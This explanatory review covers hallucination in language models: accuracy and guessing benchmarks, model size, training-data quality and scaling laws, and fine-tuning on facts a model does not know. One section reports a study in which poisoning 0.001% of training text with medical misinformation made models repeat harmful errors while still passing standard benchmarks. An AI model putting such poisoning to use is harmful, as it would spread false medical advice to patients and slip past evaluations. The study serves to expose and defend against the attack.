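The smallest models recalled almost nothing. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were the same book, Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. The much larger DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on school dropout prevention in rural areas. By the fitted formula, a model would need tens of trillions of parameters to reach 0.90 on the second topic.

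### Accuracy and the tendency to guess

A model that recalls more facts may still guess whenever its recall fails. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, measured accuracy and guessing separately. Its 6,000 short questions covered 42 categories in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out easy or ambiguous ones. The tested models had no web access and were told that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. A grading model marked each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

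Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly. The hallucination rate is

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

This is the conditional hallucination rate defined earlier, with partially correct answers counted as neither correct nor wrong.

Among models with published parameter counts, accuracy clearly rose with size, but the hallucination rate did not consistently fall. Jackson and colleagues also calculated an index that subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones. On this index, Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2 beat models of similar and larger size. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the article that launched the test, reports that Llama 3.1 405B beat larger versions of Kimi K2 because it guessed less, with a hallucination rate of 51%.

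To find out how many falsehoods a model actually states, a reader has to combine the two measures:

share of all questions answered wrongly = (1 − accuracy) × conditional hallucination rate

GPT-5, with reasoning effort set to high, had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered 0.61 × 0.81 = 49% of all questions wrongly. Claude 4.5 Haiku, the smallest model in Anthropic's range at the time, had an accuracy of 16% but a hallucination rate of 26%, so it answered 0.84 × 0.26 = 22% wrongly, less than half GPT-5's share.

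The hallucination rate, which covers only questions the model did not answer correctly, can rise while the share of all questions answered wrongly falls. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently and costs 20 percent more* reports an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86% for GPT-5.5. That rate is higher than GPT-5's, but GPT-5.5 answered 0.43 × 0.86 = 37% of all questions wrongly, compared with 49% for GPT-5.

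For example, suppose a small model answers 20 of 100 questions correctly and 40 wrongly, and abstains on the other 40. Its conditional rate is 40/80, or 50%. A larger model answers those last 40 correctly and the rest exactly as the small model did, so it has 60 correct answers, 40 wrong ones and no abstentions. Its conditional rate is 40/40, or 100%, although it gives no more wrong answers than the small model.

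In October 2026 Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, which leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with earlier ones. It has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. As of 1 November 2026, the most accurate model on *AA-Omniscience v1.1* was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, with 68% correct and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answered 22% of all questions wrongly, or 69% of those it didn't answer correctly.

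Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures imply that it answered about 59% of all questions correctly and about 5% incorrectly. Fable 5.1 therefore answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but gave more than four times as many false answers. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

The tendency to guess can also change sharply between successive versions of a model. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that Google's rate on the earlier test fell by 38 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. xAI's Grok 4.20 then set a record low of about 22%, although it was well behind the leading models in general ability, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin*. Such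 shifts are more likely due to changes in post-training than to changes in size, but the companies have not released the information needed to check.

### Why HalluHard gives a different answer

In another test from early 2026, the larger models in a family did hallucinate less. For *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) wrote 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and had another model ask two follow-up questions in each conversation. Outside programming, the tested models had to cite a source for their factual claims. An automated judge searched for the source, read its full text where possible, and counted a claim as a hallucination if the source did not exist or did not fully support it. The judge agreed with human annotators 97% of the time on whether a source was real and 88% of the time on whether it supported the claim.

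The rates below are averages over the four subjects, measured without web search. The rate in each subject is the share of checked claims that were hallucinations, except in programming, where it is the share of responses with at least one invented package or function.

| Family | Smallest or fastest model | Middle model | Top model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | nano: 85.1% | mini: 75.9% | GPT-5: 71.8% |
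| Claude 4.5 | Haiku: 79.5% | Sonnet: 65.6% | Opus: 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 | Flash: 69.5% | – | Pro: 61.9% |

The improvement varied by subject. Between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5, the rate fell from 77% to 53% on legal questions but only from 95% to 93% on medical guidelines. Web search made a larger difference than moving up a model tier, cutting the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 from 60% to 30%.

Claude Haiku did worse than Claude Sonnet on HalluHard but had a lower hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, 26% against 48%, mainly because the two tests use different denominators. AA-Omniscience divides wrong answers by all the questions the model didn't answer correctly, so each abstention lowers the rate. HalluHard divides false claims by all the claims the judge could check, so abstentions don't count and each correct claim lowers the rate.

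Dividing the number of wrong answers on AA-Omniscience by the total number of correct and wrong answers, leaving out partially correct ones, gives a measure closer to HalluHard's.

| Model | Accuracy | Conditional hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
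| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 37% | 39% |

Haiku has by far the lowest conditional rate and the highest rate in the last column. When it gave an answer, it was wrong slightly more often than GPT-5. A user who wants the fewest false answers would prefer Haiku, while one who wants to rely on the answers a model gives would prefer GPT-5.5.

The tasks also differ. AA-Omniscience requires one short fact per answer and encourages abstention, whereas HalluHard requires long answers with citations, so models have little reason to abstain. Fan and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Ravichander and colleagues that larger models generally hallucinate less on tasks that call for an answer, but not necessarily on tasks that call for a refusal. A 2024 study in *Nature* similarly found that larger and more instructable models often gave wrong answers where earlier ones had avoided the question.

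Fan and colleagues also asked models a separate set of 350 short questions about artworks and papers, some real but obscure and others invented. The models tended to abstain when the item was invented and to guess when it was real but obscure. The researchers suspect that obscure items appear in the training text just often enough to prompt a guess. If so, adding a few mentions of a fact to the training text could move a model from abstaining to answering wrongly before it learns to answer correctly.

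Letting a model reason before it answers had mixed effects. On HalluHard, it reduced GPT-5's hallucination rate from 71.8% to 64.8% but made no meaningful difference to DeepSeek's model. In the study of scholarly references, it raised Qwen3 8B's score from 0.05 to 0.11 but lowered the 14B version's from 0.23 to 0.17 and the 32B version's from 0.29 to 0.21. These comparisons varied how the models were run, so they don't measure the effect of sound reasoning in the training data.

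### Undisclosed training data

Differences other than size weaken these comparisons, as they do those between successive commercial models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish parameter counts for the models in the HalluHard table, so even their order by size is partly inferred from names and prices. The models in a family also trained on different text. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini have a knowledge cutoff of May 2024, while the full GPT-5's is September 2024. Claude Opus 4.5 has a later cutoff than Haiku or Sonnet.

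Size also can't explain some of the gaps between models with published sizes. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32 on scholarly references, while Gemma 3 27B, which is more than three times as large, scored 0.22. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.61, while Llama 3.3 70B, which is the same size, scored 0.45. Smith and colleagues suggest that cleaner or more relevant training text gives some model families an advantage at every size, but they couldn't test this because they had no access to the text.

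The 40% left after size (42%) and coverage (18%) therefore can't be attributed to data quality alone, because it also includes differences in post-training, model design and the topics themselves, as well as chance. The 42% may include some of the effect of data quality too. If developers give their larger models better text, the benefit appears as an effect of size in a statistical fit. If they use larger models to improve smaller ones, as Meta did with Llama 3, the same fit may understate the effect of size. None of these studies recorded how many human raters each developer employed or how much preference data it used, so their results can't be used to rank the number of raters against model size and data quality.

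Smith and colleagues conclude that a causal test would require pretraining experiments that vary topic frequency independently of model size. The knowledge-graph experiment varied the number of facts in this way, but only with small models and isolated triplets.

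## Better and worse pretraining text

Researchers can isolate the effect of training text by training copies of one model on different text and comparing the results. This avoids the main weakness of comparing released models, whose makers change size, text and post-training together. But most of these experiments measure exam scores or loss rather than false statements, so they provide only indirect evidence about hallucination.

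### Training on junk posts

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested whether trivial social-media text damages a model that has already been pretrained and post-trained. They took one million public posts from Twitter (now X) and defined junk in two ways.

Under the popularity definition, junk posts have fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total, regardless of their content. The comparison posts, or control text, have more than 100 tokens and no reactions. For the content definition, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini labelled posts as junk if they contained material such as conspiracy theories, exaggerated claims or clickbait, and as high-quality if they were accurate, educational or clearly reasoned. Three human annotators agreed with its labels 76% of the time. The content definition thus mixes two kinds of data quality, accuracy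 and soundness of reasoning, neither of which the popularity definition measures directly.

Long posts without reactions came to only 1.22 million tokens, so the researchers cut every data set to that size. They trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Qwen3 4B on the posts for three passes, then briefly fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples of instructions and answers so that it would still follow requests. The junk and control runs used the same models, number of tokens and training method, so any systematic difference between their results should come from the posts.

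The main reasoning test was ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice questions in school science. The models had to write out their reasoning before they answered. The researchers also mixed junk and control posts in different proportions, with these results for Llama 3 8B (percentage of correct answers):

| Definition of junk | 0% junk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 57.2 |
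| Content | 76.6 | 77.6 | 77.3 | 77.6 | 67.7 |

When junk was defined by popularity, accuracy fell with every increase in the share of junk posts, which makes a chance result less likely. With junk defined by content, accuracy fell only when all the posts were junk.

Llama 3 8B was the most sensitive of the four models. Its accuracy was 14.9 points lower with pure popular junk than with pure control text, compared with drops of 6.7 points for Qwen2.5 0.5B, 4.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and 3.9 for Qwen3 4B. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, lost less than half as much as the largest, Llama 3 8B.

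The researchers also tested Llama 3 70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters as the 8B version. After training only on popular junk, the 70B model scored about 5 points lower on ARC-Challenge when answering without written reasoning, and the 8B model about 6 points lower. On an easier set of questions, the 70B model lost 2.3 points and the 8B model 7.5. The extra size thus gave some protection on easy questions but very little on hard ones. The researchers compared the 70B model only with its original version, so some of its loss may come from further training of any kind.

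### How much of the damage comes from junk

Llama 3 8B scored 77.2 on ARC-Challenge before it trained on any posts, so even the control posts lowered its score by 5 points. Xing and colleagues also trained it on the same number of tokens from two other sources. It scored 66.6 after training on C4, a filtered web corpus, and 66.8 after training on randomly chosen posts. Junk lowered the score by 20 points, to 57.2, and ordinary web text lowered it by about half as much. Because the control posts lowered the score unusually little, the score after junk was 14.9 points below the control score but only 9.4 below the web text score.

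The evidence against social-media text is stronger for long-context use, which means finding and combining information in a long document. Llama originally scored 93.9 on RULER, a test of this skill. It scored 90.3 after training on web text, 89.7 after control posts, 76.4 after random posts and 71.0 after popular junk.

Length and popularity both contributed. Selecting posts by popularity alone produced a 16.6-point gap between junk and control on ARC-Challenge, and selecting by length alone produced a 10.0-point gap. It is unclear why popularity matters, since the model never sees the number of likes. The short, popular posts contained more anger and negative sentiment than the control posts, but the researchers treat this only as a possible explanation. Repetition is an unlikely explanation, since 5.1% of the junk posts were exact duplicates, compared with 14.1% of the control posts.

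Llama 3's pretraining corpus had more than ten million times as many tokens as the junk posts. The posts had such a large effect partly because the model trained on them last, and partly because each batch of text changed its parameters strongly. When the researchers made those changes ten times smaller, the model trained on pure junk scored 46.3 on ARC-Challenge without written reasoning, close to its original 47.5. When they made them ten times larger, it scored 25.2. Their result applies to developers who update a finished model with newly collected text. They did not try to reproduce pretraining from scratch, in which a huge amount of other text would dilute the junk.

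### Skipped reasoning and incomplete recovery

GPT-4o-mini also sorted Llama's wrong answers by what had gone wrong. The most common failure was answering without any reasoning, which accounted for more than 70% of the failures in every group and 84% after training on popular junk. In other cases the model wrote a plan but skipped some of its steps.

A separate analysis compared popular junk with short posts of any popularity. The model trained on popular junk got 501 questions wrong, and about 59 of those failures (11.8%) involved a factual error in the reasoning. The model trained on short posts got 402 wrong, and about 134 of those (33.3%) involved such an error. The lower figure for popular junk does not mean that it made the model more truthful, because a model that writes no reasoning cannot state a false fact in it.

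The study measured reasoning, long-context use, safety and personality, but not factual hallucination. The safety and personality results were less consistent. On one safety test, popular junk raised Llama's risk of following harmful instructions from 68.0 to 88.8 on a 100-point scale, but junk defined by content left it almost unchanged, at 84.4 compared with 83.8. Llama's psychopathy score was 39.7 with control posts and 75.7 with popular junk. It had been 2.2 before training, so the control posts, which were supposed to be harmless, also raised it. The corresponding score for Qwen2.5 7B rose only from 0.3 to 1.1.

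Skipped reasoning could still lead to false answers to questions that have a method, but it should matter much less for arbitrary facts.

The researchers also tried to repair the model by asking it to criticise and revise its own answers, but it made more errors. After six rounds with criticism from GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, it skipped its reasoning about as rarely as the original model did, though GPT-4o-mini may have supplied part of the reasoning itself.

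They then trained it further, either on up to 50,000 instruction examples or on up to 2.4 million tokens of clean web text. The instruction examples helped more. But even the best repaired models remained 17.3 points below the original on ARC-Challenge with written reasoning, compared with about 20 before the repair, and 9 points below it on RULER, compared with about 23. Long-context use therefore recovered by more than half, and reasoning hardly at all. The largest repair used only about 6 million tokens, 4.8 times as many as the junk. Nobody has shown that the damage would remain after a repair with billions of tokens.

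### A scaling law with a term for quality

Developers use scaling laws to predict a model's loss before they train it. The standard formula comes from Hoffmann and colleagues' work of 2022. For a model with M parameters trained on N tokens,

loss = A/M^α + B/N^β + E

The constants A, B, E, α and β come from fitting the formula to many trained models. A/M^α is the loss due to limited model size, B/N^β is the loss due to limited training text, and E is the loss that no model can remove, because language is never fully predictable. The formula has no term for the quality of the text.

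Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added a measure of data quality, Q:

loss = A/M^α + B/(N^β × Q^γ) + E

Q is 1 for clean text and approaches 0 as the text gets worse. In the experiments, Q was the share of undamaged samples. The researchers damaged a sample of web text by replacing half its tokens with random ones. They then trained small models on 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens, with 0 to 50% of the samples damaged. In a second series, on English-to-German translation, they blanked out half the tokens in each damaged sample.

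For web text, they estimated β at 0.396 and γ at 0.401. In the formula, a drop in quality has the same effect as multiplying the number of tokens by Q^(γ/β). The exponents are almost equal, so this factor is nearly Q, and damaging half the samples is like losing half the text. For translation, γ/β is about 0.69, so damaging half the samples is like losing 38% of the text.

The exponent γ/β determines the effective amount of text. By that measure, only translation models tolerate moderate damage better than simple theories predict, and a half-scrambled sample of web text is about as useful as no sample. Subramanyam and colleagues conclude that models in both tasks show this extra tolerance, but they base that conclusion on the low values of γ rather than on γ/β.

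### How much size better text can replace

Subramanyam and colleagues also conclude that better text can make up for a smaller model. Their main experiments used only one model size for each task, so they inferred this from the formula rather than testing it directly. A rough calculation of what the formula implies can use Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, which were A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7, β = 0.28 and E = 1.69.

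With these values, a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion clean tokens should have a loss of 0.162 + 0.281 + 1.69, or about 2.13. If damaging half of the samples has the same effect as halving the amount of text, the middle term rises to 0.342 and the loss to about 2.19. A model trained on the damaged text would then need about 39 billion parameters to reach 2.13, whereas 3.9 billion would be enough to reach 2.19 on the clean text.

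In this example, a model trained on clean text needs about 60% fewer parameters to match one trained on the damaged text. The proportion depends on the amount of text. With fewer than about 6 billion tokens, no increase in model size could make up for the damage, because the damage would add more loss than even an unlimited increase in size could remove. Scrambling half of a corpus is also much more drastic than any realistic difference between two web corpora.

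*How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Ardalani, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested more realistic changes and also varied model size. The researchers made 23 data sets from the same web crawl. They filtered 14 of them, for instance by removing offensive pages, stray code, duplicates or pages with short sentences. For the other nine, they had a language model rewrite pages as encyclopaedia-style articles, questions and answers, or textbook chapters, and mixed some of the rewritten text with the original. They trained more than 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters and fitted a scaling law for each data set.

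Changing the text altered every constant in the formula, including those in the size term, so a single quality factor in the text term is too simple. The changes in the constants also tended to have opposing effects on loss. A filter that made loss fall faster with model size usually also raised A, which increased the loss.

As a result, the ranking of the data sets changed with scale, and the best one for a small model could fall behind another for a large model. Mohri and colleagues found a similar reversal for unfiltered text. A developer therefore can't safely choose a filter based on small trial runs.

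When the results are extrapolated to the amount of computation Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model, the best model size differs between data sets by a factor of up to 14, and the best number of tokens by a factor of up to 13. The runs on filtered text used at most 8 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens, or about 1.9 × 10²¹ operations, and Meta's model took about 20,000 times as many. The factors describe how a developer should divide a fixed computing budget between model size and text. They do not mean that a model trained on better text can be one-fourteenth the size and equally good.

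The largest estimated reductions in computation came from removing duplicates. Deleting exact copies left 83% of the text but cut the computation needed to reach a given loss by a factor of about 100. Deleting near-copies as well raised that factor to about 300, according to Ardalani and colleagues. They also estimate that training on text without near-copies takes a tenth of the computation needed after deleting only exact copies. That would imply a factor of 1,000 rather than 300, so these figures are very rough.

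Removing duplicates could reduce hallucination by freeing capacity the model would otherwise use on copied pages, but it could also increase hallucination, because models need repetition to memorise facts. The study can't settle this because it measured only loss, and a fluent falsehood can be as easy to predict as a true sentence. A quality filter may also favour some groups' writing, and loss is a poor guide to that bias.

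Greater size can even hurt performance when text is scarce. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* reports an experiment in which ordinary language models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters were trained on the same 1 billion tokens, repeated 96 times. The larger models did worse on benchmarks, whereas better text improved the results at 1 billion parameters. Better text clearly helped more than greater size in this unusual situation, but the benchmarks again tested general ability, not hallucination.

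### Reasoning-rich text in Microsoft's phi models

Microsoft's phi models are the best-known attempt to make up for small size with better text, especially text that shows sound reasoning. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 14 billion parameters trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Text written by language models made up 40% of the training mixture, rewritten web pages another 15%, and ordinary web pages only 15%. The rest was code, academic papers, books and similar material.

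Much of the machine-written text consists of exercises, discussions and worked solutions. A person's solution to a mathematics problem may begin with the final answer, which a model then has to predict before it has seen any of the steps. A language model writes its solution one token at a time, so the steps come in an order that another model can follow. Microsoft's team also had a model criticise and revise its own drafts, tested code by running it, and replaced doubtful answers with the majority answer from several attempts.

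The table compares phi-4 with its predecessor and other models of the time. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, MATH contains competition math problems, and SimpleQA tests recall of short facts.

| Model | Parameters | GPQA | MATH | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-3 | 14 billion | 31.2 | 44.6 | 7.6 |
| phi-4 | 14 billion | 56.1 | 80.4 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 42.9 | 75.6 | 5.4 |
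| Qwen 2.5 | 72 billion | 49.0 | 80.0 | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 49.1 | 66.3 | 20.9 |
| GPT-4o | not published | 50.6 | 74.6 | 39.4 |

(Meta reports 77 for Llama 3.3 on MATH. Microsoft's team suspects that the lower score here is due to strict formatting rules.)

On MATH, phi-4 equalled a model five times its size, and on GPQA it beat every other model in the table. It also did well on school mathematics competitions held in November 2024, after the team had collected all its training data, so it had not simply memorised the answers. But on SimpleQA it scored lowest of all. Training on text rich in reasoning made up for much of phi-4's smaller size in mathematics and science, but not in the recall of facts.

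Differences in design and post-training could explain part of this pattern, so the team's experiments on the training text itself are more informative. The team trained one 13-billion-parameter model only on machine-written text and another on equal parts machine-written text and rewritten web pages, then compared both with phi-3, which had trained on both machine-written and web text. The model trained only on machine-written text scored 4.9 points higher than phi-3 on MATH but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. The model that also trained on rewritten pages scored 8.1 points higher on MATH and 7.7 points lower on TriviaQA.

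Abdin and colleagues also observed that models trained only on machine-written text hallucinated more. This counts against the strong claim, since the text with more worked reasoning led to more hallucination in models of almost the same size. The machine-written text probably led to more hallucination because it contained fewer facts. The rewritten web pages restored some of them, which would explain why they halved the drop in TriviaQA scores.

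Further trials held the number of tokens fixed and changed only the mixture, so adding text that teaches reasoning left less room for text that supplies facts. A mixture dominated by machine-written text scored 4.0 points higher than phi-4's final recipe on MATH and 3.0 lower on TriviaQA. A mixture that replaced part of the machine-written text with filtered web pages scored 0.7 points lower than the final recipe on MATH and 6.9 higher on TriviaQA. The team chose a compromise, giving up a little performance on other tests to improve the model's knowledge.

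### Low recall and abstention in phi-4

A SimpleQA score of 3.0 does not reveal how often phi-4 states falsehoods, because the other 97% could be wrong answers or abstentions.

Microsoft trained phi-4 to abstain from questions it couldn't answer. After fine-tuning, the model went through two rounds of training on pairs of better and worse answers. The first round had about 250,000 pairs, including 3,000 in a category called "unknown + safety". The second had about 842,000, including 43,842 in that category. The category combines unanswerable questions with unsafe requests, so the number of pairs that taught abstention is unclear, but it was at most about 5% of either round.

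Comparing phi-3 with phi-4 suggests that abstention affected SimpleQA scores. After pretraining, phi-4 was only 0.7 points behind phi-3 on TriviaQA, so the two base models had similar knowledge. On SimpleQA, the finished phi-4 scored less than half as much as phi-3. More frequent abstention could cause this drop and would also reduce false answers. A low SimpleQA score may therefore come from a model that lacks many facts but often abstains instead of guessing.

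The phi models do not test the three factors independently. The earlier phi models learned much of their material from GPT-4, a much larger model, and the team calls GPT-4o the teacher of phi-4. As with Llama 3, the data for a small model depended partly on a larger one. GPT-4o also replaced human raters in the second round of preference training, scoring each answer for accuracy, style and detail. The phi-4 results therefore can't show whether more human raters would have helped.

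Nvidia's more recent Nemotron Nano 9B V2, a small model, does well for its size on AA-Omniscience, which penalises false answers. But that comparison did not isolate the effect of training text, so the result may be due to post-training that discouraged guessing.

### Small amounts of false medical text

The phi experiments varied the amount of reasoning and factual coverage in the text, but none of it was deliberately falsified. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of accuracy in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. They replaced a small part of The Pile, a popular public training corpus, with medical misinformation and compared models trained on the altered corpus with counterparts trained on the original.

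Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens made models more likely to repeat medical errors. NYU Langone, a New York medical centre, describes the resulting increase in the risk of medical harm as significant. Yet the altered models did as well as the unaltered ones on the open benchmarks developers routinely use to evaluate medical models.

An average measure of data quality would also miss the change. In the formula with the quality term, replacing 0.001% of the text reduces Q from 1 to 0.99999. With γ as estimated for web text, this increases the text term by about 0.0004%, which is too little to notice. The formula was built on random damage spread across the whole corpus, but the false medical text was all wrong in a particular direction. A tiny share of a corpus can also be a large share of its text on one subject, so there may be few true sentences to counteract a falsehood about a rarely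 discussed treatment.

Mohri and colleagues allowed for this kind of harm when they argued against filtering. Filters that remove duplicates, offensive words or clumsy prose would not remove the text that causes it. Accurate text can't prevent errors that come from missing facts, but the medical experiment shows that accuracy can greatly affect hallucination even when it doesn't visibly change a model's benchmark scores. To detect errors that benchmarks miss, developers have to check what a model states about the subject itself.

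## Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Fine-tuning a model on accurate examples can make it hallucinate more if the examples contain facts it did not learn in pretraining. Checking the examples against a reference work would not reveal which facts are new to the model.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with one of Google's PaLM 2 models. They asked the base model about each fact many times, with different sample questions in the prompt, and sorted the facts into four groups:

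- Highly known: the model's top answer is always correct.
- Maybe known: its top answer is sometimes correct.
- Weakly known: its top answer is never correct, but the correct one sometimes appears when the model chooses tokens more randomly.
- Unknown: the correct answer never appears.

A fact that occurred only once in the pretraining text is likely to be in one of the last two groups.

They then fine-tuned the model on data sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, so early in training it had learned mainly how to answer this type of question, and the unknown facts had done little harm. When training continued for 50 epochs, the model learned the unknown facts too, and its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly with their share of the data.

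Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other highly known facts held out of training. Accuracy peaked at 93% in the first one or two epochs, then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown facts. When they left the unknown facts out of training, accuracy stayed at about 96%. That run had only half as many examples, but Gekhman and colleagues had found the same effect in their earlier study with the number of examples held constant.

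Facts that the model knew less firmly suffered more. Accuracy on maybe-known facts fell from about 64% to 43%.

### Learning to guess or losing old facts

One explanation is that fine-tuning teaches the model to guess. If it is trained to answer confidently when it doesn't know the answer, it learns to do the same with other unfamiliar questions. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the answers in its unfamiliar training examples. If the answers in those examples are "I don't know", the model can learn to give that answer too.

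Another explanation is that the new facts damage the old ones, either because the model runs out of capacity or because similar facts interfere with each other. To distinguish between these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model that invented places were in real countries, and gave the places two kinds of names. Some combined parts of real city names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were arbitrary codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If guessing were the cause, both kinds should do similar harm, since the model knew neither. If limited capacity were the cause, the harm should depend on the number of new facts and not on the names.

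The model learned all the new facts, whether the names were city-like or codes. With a million city-like names, its accuracy on real places it knew before fine-tuning fell by 39 percentage points, but with codes it never fell by more than about 4 points. The form of the country names made almost no difference.

The researchers also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of each city-like name with pieces of code. They measured how closely the base model's internal representation of each kind of name resembled its representations of real cities, on a scale where 1 means pointing in the same direction.

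| Invented name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost after 10,000 new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified model of memory. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" as an answer for Milan, in proportion to the similarity between the two names' representations. The chance of forgetting an old fact then rises with

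η√(S/d) / m

where η is the learning rate, d is the number of dimensions in a representation, and m is the lead of the correct answer over its closest rival. S is the number of new facts multiplied by their mean squared similarity to the old one.

This reproduces the order of the four rows, but not the size of the effects. Using the similarities in the table, S for a million codes is at least 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000. For 10,000 city-like names, it can't exceed 10,000. The codes should therefore have done more damage, but they caused a drop of about 4 points, compared with 10 for the city-like names. The researchers present the theory as qualitative, and similarity in the layer they measured may not be the similarity that matters.

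Their experiment is good evidence that interference causes forgetting, but it doesn't rule out that models also learn to guess. They count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model could answer the question before fine-tuning, whereas Kang and colleagues studied questions that were unfamiliar to begin with. A model could forget Milan through interference and also learn to invent answers about towns it has never encountered. Codes also don't look like ordinary names, so a model might learn to guess only when it sees a code.

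### Where the damage occurs

Transformer language models have attention layers, which carry information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which appear to store much of the factual knowledge. Zucchet and colleagues attribute the damage from fine-tuning mainly to the feed-forward layers. When they fine-tuned their biography model on new people, its performance on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones, while its attention patterns hardly changed. They also reproduced the collapse in a small network without attention layers.

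Further training on people who already appeared in the model's training data did not cause this harm. In one model, where 120,000 people had appeared only rarely, it raised accuracy on those people from around 50% to nearly 70%.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, instead emphasise attention. In their experiments, models trained on unknown facts attended less to the person's name in a question, and accuracy fell along with attention. Because a common cause could explain both changes, the researchers also added a penalty for changing the output of the attention layers, which substantially reduced the loss of accuracy on the affected questions. Both kinds of layer may be involved, and the two teams used different models and training data.

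### Correct reasoning about unfamiliar people

Dang and colleagues also tested whether sound reasoning in the examples prevents the damage. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. They first taught Qwen2.5 1.5B the facts about 2,000 of these people, half to be used for fine-tuning and half for testing, and taught it nothing about the other 1,000.

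Some of the fine-tuning examples were plain questions, and others required reasoning, such as finding the year of the tenth anniversary of someone's death. In the worked answer, the year of death is 2017, and adding ten gives 2027. Every step is correct whether or not the model knew the year of death.

When all the examples used known people, the model correctly answered 67.7% of the anniversary questions about the test group. When the researchers used unknown people for that one task, accuracy fell to 9.1%. Accuracy fell from 70.7% to 14.1% on a task about the letters in the name of a person's major, but only from 91.4% to 84.9% on the question of which of two people died first.

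Both versions used the same style of reasoning, so they differed only in how well their facts matched what the model already knew. Well-reasoned examples can therefore increase hallucination if their premises are new to the model. This limits the claim that sound reasoning matters most, although the experiment did not compare good reasoning with bad.

The damage spread to other questions mainly through similar wording. The average loss was 18.8 points for questions with the same meaning and similar wording, 16.6 for those with similar wording but a different meaning, and 6.7 for those with the same meaning but very different wording. This agrees with the result for city-like names, since "Bergadena" has no meaning and resembles real names only in spelling.

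The overall share of unknown facts can be a misleading guide to the harm they do. Dang and colleagues found that a small number of unknown facts did much more harm when the training data included no known facts of the same type. For instance, a few unfamiliar universities did more harm when they were the only universities in the data. In that case, the model also had fewer university questions to practise on, which may explain some of the difference.

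### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the model has learned the unknown facts. This only works if the damage occurs late in training, but Zucchet and colleagues observed it within a few hundred steps, and in Dang and colleagues' experiment a single epoch halved accuracy on the affected type of question.

Kaplan and colleagues tested two other methods. In self-distillation, they trained the model on known facts for one epoch and saved a copy. They then trained the model on all the facts, with a penalty whenever its next-token probabilities moved away from the copy's. In parameter freezing, they updated only the attention layers and left the other parameters unchanged.

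| Method | New facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

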